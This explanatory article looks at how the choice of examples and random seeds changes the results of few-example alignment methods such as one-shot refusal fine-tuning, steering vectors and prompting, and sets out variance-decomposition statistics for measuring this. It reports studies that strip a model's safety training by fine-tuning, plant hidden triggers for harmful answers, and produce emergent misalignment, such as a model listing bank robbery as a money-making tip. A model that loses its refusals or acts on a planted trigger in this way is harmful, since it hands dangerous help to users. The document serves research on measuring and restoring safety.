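# How the choice of example and random seed affects few-example alignment methods

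## Few-example interventions and where chance enters them

A few-example intervention changes a language model's behaviour using between one and a few dozen examples. Researchers use these methods to make a model refuse harmful requests, to shift its opinions or tone, and to test how easily its safety training can be undone. The results can depend on which examples are used and on randomness in the procedure.

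Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, took the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and spoiled its safety training by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. Its harmful response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model fulfils, rose to 95.5%. They then fine-tuned it on a single refusal, a question about bypassing system security checks with a two-sentence answer declining to help, and the rate fell to 0.0%. A selection algorithm had picked that refusal from 256 candidates. Would another refusal have done as well? On an older model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same team tried 14 refusals one at a time and ended with rates anywhere from 0.0% to 16.4%. Their table holds one rate per refusal, which leaves open how far each would have moved under another random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. (A run is one complete application of a method,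 with one set of examples and one seed.)

### Tuning, steering and prompting

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, groups methods for adapting a trained model by what they change. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, prompting changes its input, and inference-time control, which includes steering vectors, changes how it generates text.

Tuning continues the model's training on new examples. Each step measures how poorly the model predicts the desired answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so many researchers use LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, together called a LoRA adapter. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*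 (2026) describes the adapter as a matrix $B$ of size $d \times r$ and a matrix $A$ of size $r \times k$. The tuned model uses $W_0 + BA$, up to a scaling factor. If $d$ and $k$ are both 4,096 and the rank $r$ is 32, $B$ and $A$ together hold about 262,000 numbers, while $W_0$ holds nearly 17 million.

Steering leaves all weights alone and alters the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the researcher adds to those activations at run time. The common recipe comes from Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They took multiple-choice questions and appended to each either the answer that shows a behaviour ($c_p$) or the answer that shows its opposite ($c_n$). They recorded the activations $a_L$ at one layer $L$ in both cases and averaged the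 differences over the whole set $\mathcal{D}$ of questions $p$:

$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ a_L(p, c_p) - a_L(p, c_n) \right]$$

This takes only forward passes, with no training. The formula does not require a large $\mathcal{D}$. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes a one-pair version, which runs two contrasting prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other, multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds the result. Panickssery and colleagues later used hundreds of pairs because a larger set reduces noise in the vector.

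In prompting, the researcher places demonstrations, which are example questions with their answers, before the real question, and the model tends to continue in the same way. Much of the literature calls this in-context learning. Prompting does not directly change the model's weights or activations.

Emergent misalignment is an effect of tuning rather than a method. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, define it as harmful behaviour in unrelated domains after fine-tuning on a narrow task, which is usually itself harmful. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance. When asked for ten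 quick ways to make money, it listed "Rob a bank" first. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found harmlessness scores from 73 to 99 depending on the test question. Training sets of thousands of examples fall outside the few-example range, but researchers have also looked for small interventions that produce or remove emergent misalignment.

### The points of entry

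Two applications of what looks like the same method can differ in eight ways. The table lists them in the order they arise.

| Point of entry | Tuning | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Example taken from the pool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wording of the example | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Order of the examples | With two or more | Not for an average | With two or more |
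| Initial weights of the trained part | For LoRA and other added parts | Only if training produces the vector | No |
| Hardware nondeterminism | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decoding randomness | At temperatures above zero | At temperatures above zero | At temperatures above zero |
| Model that judges the answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Researchers usually fix the candidate pool before the experiment, so it is easy to overlook. Zhang, He and colleagues built theirs from harmful instructions in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write the refusals. A different pool can offer different best and typical examples. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) varied the pool in text-classification tasks by redrawing the 1,000 labelled items from which demonstrations could come. They counted a factor as important if it contributed at least as much variation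 as all the other factors together, and the redraw met this criterion in 16 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The choice of demonstrations within the pool was the most important factor for most models.

Examples with the same content can be worded differently. Two refusals of the same request, for instance, can differ in length, politeness or the reason given. Braun compared seven ways of phrasing the prompts used to compute a steering vector. The resulting vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

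In prompting, the order of the demonstrations may matter less than some experiments suggest. *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (Pecher, Srba and Bielikova, 2024), a review of 415 papers, cites experiments in which reordering the demonstrations took a model from state-of-the-art accuracy to random guessing. In their own experiments, Pecher and colleagues found that order was not consistently important once they averaged over the other sources of variation, and they argue that earlier studies had credited it with effects that belonged to other factors. In tuning, order determines which examples the model is trained on first. Order does not affect an averaged steering vector, apart from rounding, because a sum is the same in any order.

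Initial weights are a source of chance when training adds new weights to a model. LoRA normally starts one of its two matrices at random values and the other at zero, so each seed gives training a different starting point. Full fine-tuning of an existing chat model starts from the model's current weights, whatever the seed. If there is only one example, there is also no order to shuffle, so the seed has almost no effect on training unless it uses dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network). An averaged steering vector has no training seed once the examples are fixed, so any variation in its measured effect between runs comes from the sampled answers, the judge or the hardware.

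Hardware nondeterminism comes from how graphics processors split up work. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and training can amplify the difference. Changing software versions has similar effects. Pecher and colleagues reduced these effects by forcing deterministic settings and keeping the same libraries and machines throughout, but they say this controls them only in part.

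Decoding randomness enters when the model answers test questions. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word. Above zero it samples, so the same question can get a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. Studies of emergent misalignment usually sample at temperature 1 and ask each question many times. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues took 50 or 100 answers per question, and *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* used 50, for 400 answers per condition. With 400 answers, if a model's true rate of harmful answers is 20%, sampling alone will typically make the measured rate up to two percentage points too high or too low.

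Finally, most of this work uses another language model to decide which answers count as harmful. Zhang, He and colleagues used a purpose-built classifier for one measure and GPT-4 for another. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used a stricter grader than Betley and colleagues had and resampled incoherent answers, so the misalignment rates in the two papers are not directly comparable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used three judge models to save money but never mixed them within a paired comparison, which seems the right precaution.

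### Why few examples raise the stakes

Every example has incidental features besides the behaviour it is supposed to teach. A refusal about computer security, for instance, also has a topic, a length and a phrasing. Across thousands of examples, these features mostly cancel out while what the examples share adds up, but with a single example there is nothing to cancel them.

If a steering vector is the mean of $n$ independently drawn activation differences, each with variance $\sigma^2$, then its variance is $\sigma^2/n$. The typical error of a vector from 100 pairs is therefore a tenth of that of a vector from one pair. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) proves a similar result for vectors that separate examples of a concept from random examples. When the concept examples are fixed, the variance is inversely proportional to the number of random examples.

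Braun measured how quickly this happens, using Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets about assistant behaviour and personality. He built a reference vector for each dataset from 500 pairs, then drew smaller sets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times at each size. He compared the direction of each resulting vector with the reference by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most datasets passed 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. These figures are probably a little high, because he drew the smaller sets from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Even the smallest sets had 15 pairs, far more than the single example a one-shot method uses.

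Braun's seven phrasings suggest that a direction can be unstable without making behaviour unstable. Still, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports better steering from larger sets of contrasting examples, even though the raw difference between the positive and negative averages shrank as the sets grew. Vectors from small sets also worked best at lower steering strengths.

Prompting shows a similar pattern. In classification experiments by Pecher and colleagues, the importance score for the choice of demonstrations fell from 0.39 with 2 shots to 0.02 with 10 when Zephyr-7B performed a sentiment task. A score above zero means that the factor outweighs all the others combined. However, some papers in a survey by the same group found that more examples did not noticeably reduce the variation in results.

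Tuning has no equally simple formula, because each update changes the model that the next update acts on. If all refusals push the weights in nearly the same direction, training on one may have much the same effect as training on many. Zhang, He and colleagues argue from gradient measurements that general refusals do push in nearly the same direction. The 16.4% that remained after tuning on one of their category-specific refusals suggests that this similarity has limits.

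### Describing the spread

Three statistical terms recur in this literature, and confusing them can make a result look much steadier than it is. The standard deviation is the typical distance of individual results from their mean. The standard error is the typical distance of the measured mean from the true mean, estimated as $s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ independent runs with standard deviation $s$. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that would capture the true mean in 95% of cases if the whole experiment were repeated many times.

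*Topological Steering* (2026) reports a steering method's improvement over a simpler baseline for five random seeds, with everything else unchanged. The improvements ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0127, with a mean of 0.0092 and a standard deviation of 0.0022. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of about 0.0010, and applying the usual small-sample correction gives a confidence interval of roughly 0.0065 to 0.0119. The largest improvement lies outside this interval, which is not a problem because the interval estimates the mean. With more runs, the interval would shrink, but the spread between individual runs would stay about the same.

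What a confidence interval measures also depends on what changed between the runs. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), a study of steering in models stored at reduced numerical precision, likewise computes confidence intervals from five repetitions, but each repetition draws fresh contrast pairs and fresh test items. Its intervals therefore include variation from the choice of examples. An interval computed over seeds with fixed examples does not include that variation, however narrow it is.

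### Existence claims and typical-case claims

"One example is enough" can mean that at least one example produces the effect (an existence claim) or that an example drawn from a stated pool usually does (a typical-case claim). Let $h(e, s)$ be the harmful response rate after a run with example $e$ and seed $s$, and let $\tau$ be the highest rate that still counts as success. The existence claim requires $h(e, s) \le \tau$ for one $e$, while the typical-case claim requires it to hold with high probability when both $e$ and $s$ are drawn at random. Supporting the typical-case claim will generally take many more runs.

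The number of refusals that count as successful depends heavily on the threshold. Of the 14 that Zhang, He and colleagues tried on Llama-2-7B-Chat, four pass if success means a rate of at most 1%, eight pass at 5%, and all of them pass at 20%. The 14 were not drawn at random from the pool, so these counts are only a rough guide to the typical case.

The paper's headline result concerns a "carefully selected" instance, so it claims that such an instance exists and that the paper's algorithm can find one. That may be enough for a developer who is willing to run the algorithm, but one who writes a refusal by hand and trains on it once is relying on the typical case. Seeds complicate even the claim that a good instance exists, because a single success shows only that an example worked once, and it might not work again under a new seed.

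## Telling the effect of the example apart from the effect of the seed

Five runs that train on the same refusal with different seeds may produce similar results without showing how training on another refusal would have turned out. To separate the effect of the example from that of the seed, a researcher has to vary both and then estimate how much each contributes to the variation in results.

Statisticians do this by writing each result as a sum. Let $Y_{esr}$ be the result of repeat $r$ with example $e$ and seed $s$:

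$$Y_{esr} = \mu + A_e + B_s + (AB)_{es} + \varepsilon_{esr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean over the whole candidate pool and all seeds. The example effect $A_e$ is the average result for example $e$ across seeds, minus $\mu$, and the seed effect $B_s$ is the average result for seed $s$ across examples, minus $\mu$. The interaction $(AB)_{es}$ is the part specific to the pair that these two effects don't explain, as when one refusal works unusually well with one set of initial weights. The repeat noise $\varepsilon_{esr}$ is the variation between runs with the same example and seed, which comes from the hardware, the sampled answers and the judge.

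In a fully crossed design, the researcher runs every example with every seed. With $E$ examples and $S$ seeds, all drawn at random, and $R$ repeats of each pair, the variance of the average result is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2}{E} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{AB}^2}{ES} + \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{ESR}$$

and its square root is the true standard error. Each divisor counts the separate draws that go into the average. However often the researcher runs each example, there are still only $E$ of them, so $\sigma_A^2$ shrinks with $E$ alone. There are $ES$ pairs and $ESR$ runs, so the last two terms shrink much faster.

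The formula belongs to generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing for measuring how much a score depends on the marker, the task or the day. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) gives a longer version for language-model evaluations, with terms for test items, prompt wordings and judge models.

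The formula assumes that a given seed has the same role for every example. This can be true with LoRA, because seed 1 gives the same starting matrix whichever refusal the model is then trained on. But if the seed only shuffles a set of ten examples, the same seed puts unrelated examples first in different sets. Nearly all the variation it causes is then counted as interaction between seed and example set, and little as an effect of the seed itself.

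### An invented case

Suppose the standard deviations are 6 percentage points for the example, 3 for the seed, 2 for their interaction and 2 for repeat noise (these numbers are invented). The variances are then 36, 9, 4 and 4.

With one example and five seeds, the variance of the average is $36 + 9/5 + 4/5 + 4/5 = 39.4$, so the true standard error is 6.3 points. The usual formula $s/\sqrt{n}$ gives $\sqrt{17/5}$, or 1.8 points. It leaves out the example's variance of 36 because the example shifts all five results by the same amount. The results differ only through the seed, the interaction and the noise, which have a combined variance of 17.

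| Design | Runs | True standard error | What $s/\sqrt{n}$ typically gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example, five seeds | 5 | 6.3 | 1.8 |
| Five examples, one shared seed | 5 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Five examples, each with its own seed | 5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Five examples crossed with five seeds | 25 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

Running more seeds on a single example cannot reveal an example effect. Suppose the average refusal in the pool leaves a harmful response rate of 12%, and the researcher happens to pick one that does six points better. The five runs will cluster around 6%. Another thousand seeds would reduce the apparent standard error to about 0.1 points, while the true standard error would stay at 6.0. The researcher would grow more certain of a figure that describes only one refusal.

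Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the same trap in terms of correlation. If $k$ runs each have variance $\sigma^2$ and share some fixed factor, their results are correlated with strength $\rho$, and the variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + \frac{k-1}{k}\,\rho\,\sigma^2$$

The second part does not go away as $k$ grows. In the invented case, $\sigma^2$ is 53 and $\rho$ is 36/53, or 0.68, so the variance of the mean of five runs is again 39.4. However many seeds are run on one example, their mean is no more precise than the mean of 53/36, or about 1.5, fully independent runs.

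Bouthillier and colleagues compared ways of randomising training runs on five machine-learning tasks, including image classification and two language tasks. Each ideal run redrew every source of variation, including the search for training settings such as the learning rate. When they tuned those settings once and varied only the initial weights, up to 100 runs estimated performance no more reliably than about two ideal runs. Varying everything except the tuning made the same number of runs as reliable as between 2 and 100 ideal runs, depending on the task, with no extra computation per run. They therefore recommend randomising as many sources of variation as possible.

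As the table shows, five examples, each with a different seed, estimate the average almost as precisely as the full grid with a fifth of the runs, and their spread gives a valid standard error. If the researcher can do 25 runs and wants only a precise average, using 25 examples with a seed each would reduce the standard error to 1.5. However, the researcher needs the grid to measure how much of the spread came from the examples. Treating the grid's 25 results as independent makes the average look more than twice as precise as it is, as the last row shows.

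### Reading a grid

The researcher can run every example with every seed and arrange the results in a table, with examples as rows and seeds as columns. Every row contains the same seeds, so the seed effects shift all the row averages equally and cancel when the researcher compares rows. In the invented case, with one run per cell, the row averages have a variance of $36 + 8/5 = 37.6$ and the column averages a variance of $9 + 8/5 = 10.6$. Subtracting the row and column effects from each cell leaves a variance of 8. Each average covers five cells, so the researcher subtracts 8/5 from the variances of the row and column averages to get 36 for the example and 9 for the seed.

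The remaining 8 combines interaction and repeat noise, which can't be separated with only one run per cell. *DEPART* (2026), a study of how language models perform across languages, leaves out its highest-order interaction because it has only one observation for each combination of model, benchmark and language. Running each pair of example and seed at least twice makes it possible to separate interaction from noise.

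A small grid also estimates spread imprecisely. Even if five examples and five seeds gave the correct estimate of 6 points for the spread due to the example, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 3.5 to 18 points. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that applies generalizability theory to language models as raters, shows the same problem in simulated data, where the estimated variance between three models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136.

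Some researchers run only one row and one column of the grid. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) varies the seed that selects the training data while holding the training seed at 42, and also reports the spread over training seeds for one fixed selection. For random selection from one dataset, the standard deviations were 0.26 for selection and 0.41 for training at the smaller of two scales. At the larger scale they were 0.45 and 0.09. Each figure is based on only three seeds, so the apparent reversal could be due to chance. This design also cannot show whether a selection that does well under training seed 42 would do well under another.

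A single row is still enough to answer a narrower question. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeats a LoRA fine-tuning recipe with the data, settings and benchmark fixed and only the seed changing, to learn how large a difference between two recipes must be to be meaningful. The variation between training runs was about twice the error bar that papers usually quote. This is a sound check on comparisons between recipes, but it measures the seed effect for only one dataset, including any interaction between that dataset and the seed.

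### When the best example depends on the seed

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when the example and the seed interact. Suppose that under seed 1, refusal A leaves a harmful response rate of 2% and refusal B leaves 10%, and that under seed 2 the rates are reversed. A researcher who uses only seed 1 will report that A is better by eight percentage points, and one who uses only seed 2 will report that B is. Averaged over the two seeds, the refusals are equally good, with a rate of 6% each.

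When every example is run with the same default seed, the variance between examples is $\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_{AB}^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$, which combines differences between examples that hold across seeds with differences specific to that seed. The spread across the 14 refusals that Zhang, He and colleagues tried also combines the two.

Each one-factor measurement includes the interaction and the noise, so adding two of them counts both twice. The results in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) are consistent with this. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 across five small language models that varied in both initial weights and data order, 0.0076 across five that varied only in initial weights, and 0.0072 across five that varied only in data order. If the two sources acted separately and there were no other noise, the first figure should have been about 0.0105. Five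 models per condition is too few to be sure of the difference between 0.0082 and 0.0105.

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) provide much firmer numbers in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, with every combination of 25 seeds for the initial weights of its last layer and 25 seeds for the order of the training data. This took 625 runs on each of three tasks. On a fourth task they used 15 seeds of each kind, for a total of 2,100 runs across the four tasks. On a paraphrase-recognition task, the standard deviation of the score was 0.061 overall, and it averaged 0.058 with the initial weights held fixed and 0.059 with the data order held fixed.

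Dodge and colleagues concluded that the initial weights and the order of the training data matter about equally. Their figures also imply that fixing the initial weights removes only about a tenth of the variance, and fixing the order removes even less. More than 80% comes from the particular combination of the two or from noise between repeat runs, which can't be separated because each combination was run only once. On a grammar task, that share is about two thirds. These shares are large partly because some runs failed and did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Even so, some seeds were better in general. The initial weights from seed 12 ranked first on two of the four tasks, second on another and third on the last.

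These grids cross two kinds of seed, so they do not show how strongly examples and seeds interact in a few-example intervention. One reason to expect some interaction is that a harmful response rate cannot fall below zero. If refusal A brings the rate to 0% under every seed and refusal B leaves it near 15%, the seeds can change only B's result. The grid will then show an interaction even if the seeds have the same underlying effect on both. Researchers can check for this with a logistic model, which uses odds instead of percentages. Messing did so on a multiple-choice benchmark and found that the main conclusion held, with differences between questions still accounting for just over 70% of the variance.

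### The study of interactions by Pecher, Srba and Bielikova

The most thorough attempt to handle interactions when examples are scarce is *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, a 2024 study of text classification. Its results are now mainly of historical interest, since the four models it prompts date from 2022 and 2023. Its tasks ask for a label, such as the sentiment of a film review, so it doesn't measure refusal or harmful behaviour. Its method is more applicable to alignment than its numerical results.

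Pecher and colleagues begin with one factor, say the order of the demonstrations, and pick a random setting for all the others. Holding that setting fixed, they run the model under $N$ different orders and record the mean and standard deviation of the scores. They then draw a new setting for the other factors and do it again, $M$ times in all. The average of the $M$ standard deviations is what they call the contributed deviation, the typical spread that order causes. The standard deviation of the $M$ means is the mitigated deviation, the spread due to everything else. A separate batch of $N \times M$ runs, with all factors changing freely, gives the overall deviation. The score is

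$$\text{importance} = \frac{\text{contributed} - \text{mitigated}}{\text{overall}}$$

For Flan-T5 on the sentiment task, order contributed 0.869 points, the other factors contributed 1.928, and the overall deviation was 2.244, so order scored (0.869 − 1.928) / 2.244 = −0.47. The choice of demonstrations scored 0.57. In the invented case above, with $N = 10$, the same calculation would give a score of about 0.48 for the example and about −0.27 for the seed.

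The experiments varied five factors: the pool of labelled items, the split between training and test data, the order of the data, the choice of demonstrations (for prompting and meta-learning) and the initial weights (where there was training). Each factor had 200 runs for prompting (10 configurations by 20 settings) and 1,000 for fine-tuning the smaller models BERT and RoBERTa (10 by 100). The experiments also included three meta-learning methods, which train a model to adapt quickly to new tasks. The seven language datasets had between 2 and 14 classes.

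To see what the averaging achieved, Pecher and colleagues compared it with the common practice of fixing everything else at one setting. These are the standard deviations of the score on the sentiment task:

| Model and factor | All factors varying | Others fixed at one setting | Averaged over settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, order | 2.244 | 3.014 | 0.869 |
| Flan-T5, choice of demonstrations | 2.244 | 3.191 | 2.123 |
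| Zephyr-7B, order | 1.043 | 0.957 | 0.456 |
| Zephyr-7B, choice of demonstrations | 1.043 | 0.406 | 0.744 |

When the other factors were held fixed, the order of the demonstrations in Flan-T5 appeared to cause more variation than all the factors together. In Zephyr-7B, order appeared to matter more than twice as much as the choice of demonstrations, but averaging over the other factors reversed the ranking. Fixing and averaging used the same number of runs, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the difference. The single fixed setting was unrepresentative. This problem is worse than the variance formula allows for, because the formula assumes the interaction has the same variance in every setting, while some settings here were much more sensitive than others.

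However, the contributed deviation still includes the interaction after averaging over settings. In Flan-T5 on the sentiment task, the pool, the split and the choice of demonstrations all scored above 0.5, although three factors cannot each outweigh the other two. This is probably because they overlap, since redrawing the pool or the split also changes which demonstrations reach the prompt. Their contributed deviations were almost identical, between 2.12 and 2.17. A positive score is therefore good evidence that a factor matters, but weaker evidence that it matters more than everything else.

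The choice of demonstrations scored 0.25 on average across all models and datasets. The exceptions were Flan-T5 on tasks with more than two classes (average −0.39) and Zephyr-7B on paraphrases (−0.43).

Order mattered more on tasks with more classes. Its importance score averaged −0.28 on two-class tasks and 0.16 on the others, and for LLaMA-2 it rose from −0.53 on sentiment to 0.41 on a 14-class topic task. Since every class came with two demonstrations, more classes also meant a longer prompt. But when Pecher and colleagues added demonstrations per class, the importance of order did not consistently change, so prompt length is probably not the explanation. With fine-tuning, scores were lower on tasks with more classes. For BERT, the score for initial weights fell from 0.33 on sentiment to −0.50 on the 14-class task, and the score for order fell from 0.45 to −0.55.

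The importance of example order also depended on the format of the prompt. The main experiments used a prompt with an instruction and a list of permitted answers. When Pecher and colleagues switched to minimal formats, such as a review followed by "Sentiment?", order became important in many cases where it had not been. Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B were less sensitive to format than the much smaller Flan-T5. So an order effect measured with only one minimal prompt may be a result of that prompt's format.

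A follow-up by Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, supports that reading with somewhat newer models, including Qwen-3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. On multiple-choice questions, results spread over 20 to 30% on average across ten minimal prompt wordings, compared with 2 to 3% across ten wordings with clear instructions. Adding two demonstrations per class reduced the sensitivity most consistently. The follow-up varied the wording but did not test each wording with different choices of demonstrations.

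### Later crossed designs

Other researchers have since crossed demonstrations with orderings, and crossed judge models with prompts, but none of the studies below crosses training examples with training seeds.

*Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten sets of demonstrations, each in ten orders, on 15 models, including GPT-5 nano. The average standard deviation in accuracy was 2.25 points when the set changed, only 14% more than the 1.97 points when the order changed. The paper concludes that order deserves as much attention as selection.

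That contradicts the 2024 study less than it seems to. All of their classification tasks had at least four classes, and Pecher and colleagues also found that order mattered in tasks like these. Their averages for sets and for orders also both include the full interaction between the two. If most of the variation came from particular sets doing badly in particular orders, the two averages would be close together even if neither sets nor orders had much effect of their own. The averages cannot settle this, though the grid of 100 results for each model and dataset could help. On open-ended tasks such as mathematics problems, changing the set mattered 46% more than changing the order.

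The same design applies to the judge. Kishore's tutorial simulates 7,200 ratings of 120 short texts, by three models with four prompt wordings and five runs each. Repeated runs of the same combination of model and wording agreed closely, scoring 0.91 to 0.94 where 1 is perfect agreement. Once Kishore counted the choice of model and wording as sources of error, the reliability of a single rating was 0.74. Averaging five runs of the same combination raised it to 0.78, while averaging four ratings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The size of these gains depends on the variances built into the simulation, but running five seeds on one example has the same limitation, because it doesn't reduce the error from the choice of example.

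Messing uses real data, including 141 responses from a safety benchmark. The choice among three judge models accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average rating on these responses, and disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%. Variation between repeats of the same call accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and one on political ideology, standard errors computed in the ordinary way were 53 to 70% too small. Adding test questions does not fix this, because a judge's general leniency shifts the score on every question, just as an example refusal that happens to work well shifts the result under every seed.

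## Restoring safety by fine-tuning on one example

Companies that host language models often let customers fine-tune them on their own data. This can weaken a model's refusals even when the data is harmless, and sometimes a few examples are enough. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues propose that the company repair the model after the customer's training by fine-tuning it on one refusal. Their trial of 14 refusals on one damaged model also gives a rough measure of how much the choice of example matters.

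### Choosing the refusal

The selection method involves three versions of the model. The original safe model has weights $\theta_0$, the damaged model has weights $\theta^*$, and the repaired model has weights $\theta(\mathbf{w})$. Here $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of zeros and ones that marks which of the 256 candidates to train on. The method looks for the $\mathbf{w}$ that minimises

$$K_{\text{harm}}\big(\theta_0, \theta(\mathbf{w})\big) + K_{\text{task}}\big(\theta^*, \theta(\mathbf{w})\big) + \lambda \sum_i w_i^2$$

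$K$ is an average KL divergence, which measures how much one model's answer probabilities differ from another's. $K_{\text{harm}}$ averages over harmful questions and $K_{\text{task}}$ over questions from the customer's task. The first term is small if the repaired model responds to harmful questions as the original model did, and the second is small if it does the customer's task as the fine-tuned model does. The third term is the same for every choice of one refusal, since the sum is then always 1, so it matters only if the entries of $\mathbf{w}$ can take fractional values during the search.

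The problem has two levels because $\theta(\mathbf{w})$ is itself the result of training. Starting from $\theta^*$, the lower level minimises the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the selected refusals:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \arg\min_\theta \Big(-\sum_i w_i \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)\Big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_i|x_i)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives refusal $y_i$ to request $x_i$.

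The best-performing refusal responds to the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" Zhang and colleagues trained on this one example for ten epochs, or ten weight updates, at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Restoring safety to Llama-2-7B-Chat this way took 0.02 GPU-hours, a little over a minute.

At that speed, training once on each of the 256 candidates would take about five GPU-hours, plus testing time, and would have shown how the chosen refusal ranks among them. The paper includes neither this comparison nor a baseline using a randomly chosen refusal. The best candidate from a search over 256 will tend to look better than a typical one, partly through luck.

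The main experiments all use this one refusal, although the objective depends on the particular damaged model. This counts in the refusal's favour, since an example that suited only one damaged model would probably have failed on others. The paper prints three versions of the answer. One doesn't name the request it declines and another omits the opening "Sorry", so anyone repeating the experiment has to pick a version.

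### Recovery in five models

The table gives harmful response rates in per cent, before the damage, after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, and after the repair.

| Model | Original | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |
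| GPT-4.1 (ten examples) | 0.0 | 96.4 | 0.0 |

OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least ten examples, so the GPT-4.1 result is not one-shot. It is unclear from the paper whether the ten were different refusals or copies of one.

Zhang and colleagues also damaged the three newer open models by training them to adopt an obedient persona, by planting a hidden trigger for harmful answers, and by adding the question used in the repair to the harmful data, paired with a harmful answer. After the repair, the rate of harmful answers fell to 0.0% each time for Llama 3.1, to between 15.5% and 22.8% for Mistral, and to between 9.1% and 11.6% for Qwen. Raising the number of harmful examples to 500 or 1,000 made almost no difference. The repair lowered performance on database queries, school mathematics and dialogue summaries by at most 0.3 points. Adding more refusals improved safety little and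 began to reduce task performance, so Zhang and colleagues recommend using one.

In all these tests on the three newer models, the repaired model was somewhat more likely to refuse harmful requests than the original had been before any damage.

### Fourteen refusals on one model

Zhang and colleagues compared refusals by using each one to repair Llama-2-7B-Chat after it had been damaged with 100 harmful examples. They tested one refusal from each of eleven harm categories and three refusals that they call general. Their appendix lists a refusal under each of these names, probably the one used in the test. The match is not certain, because the main text's example of a category refusal, about cracking a WiFi password, is not on the list. The harm score is GPT-4's rating of the answers, from 1 for a clear refusal to 5 for full compliance.

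| Category | Request in the example | Harmful response rate (%) | Harm score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 95.2 | 4.90 |
| Malware | Code for ransomware | 16.4 | 2.61 |
| Tailored financial advice | Putting retirement savings into crypto | 15.2 | 2.31 |
| Economic harm | Manipulating the stock market | 12.4 | 2.07 |
| Hate, harassment, violence | A speech inciting racial violence | 12.4 | 1.95 |
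| Adult content | Explicit sexual material | 8.2 | 1.82 |
| Political campaigning | Propaganda for a candidate | 5.8 | 1.73 |
| Child abuse content | Exploiting minors | 3.3 | 1.62 |
| Physical harm | Building a bomb | 3.3 | 1.51 |
| Fraud, deception | Scamming people online | 3.0 | 1.36 |
| Privacy violation | A private citizen's personal data | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Illegal activity | Counterfeiting money | 0.6 | 1.10 |
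| General-3 | Causing damage | 0.3 | 1.02 |
| General-1 | Bypassing system security checks | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| General-2 | Doing something harmful or illegal | 0.0 | 1.00 |

Every refusal removed more than four fifths of the harmful answers, but whether the rate returned to the original 0.0% depended on which refusal was used. The eleven category refusals left a mean rate of 7.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points and a median of 5.8%, while the three general refusals left at most 0.3%.

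The test is unlikely to have produced this spread. Every repaired model received the same 330 harmful prompts, so 16.4% means 54 harmful answers and 0.6% means two. Scores from a different judge, GPT-4, rank the refusals in the same order, apart from ties.

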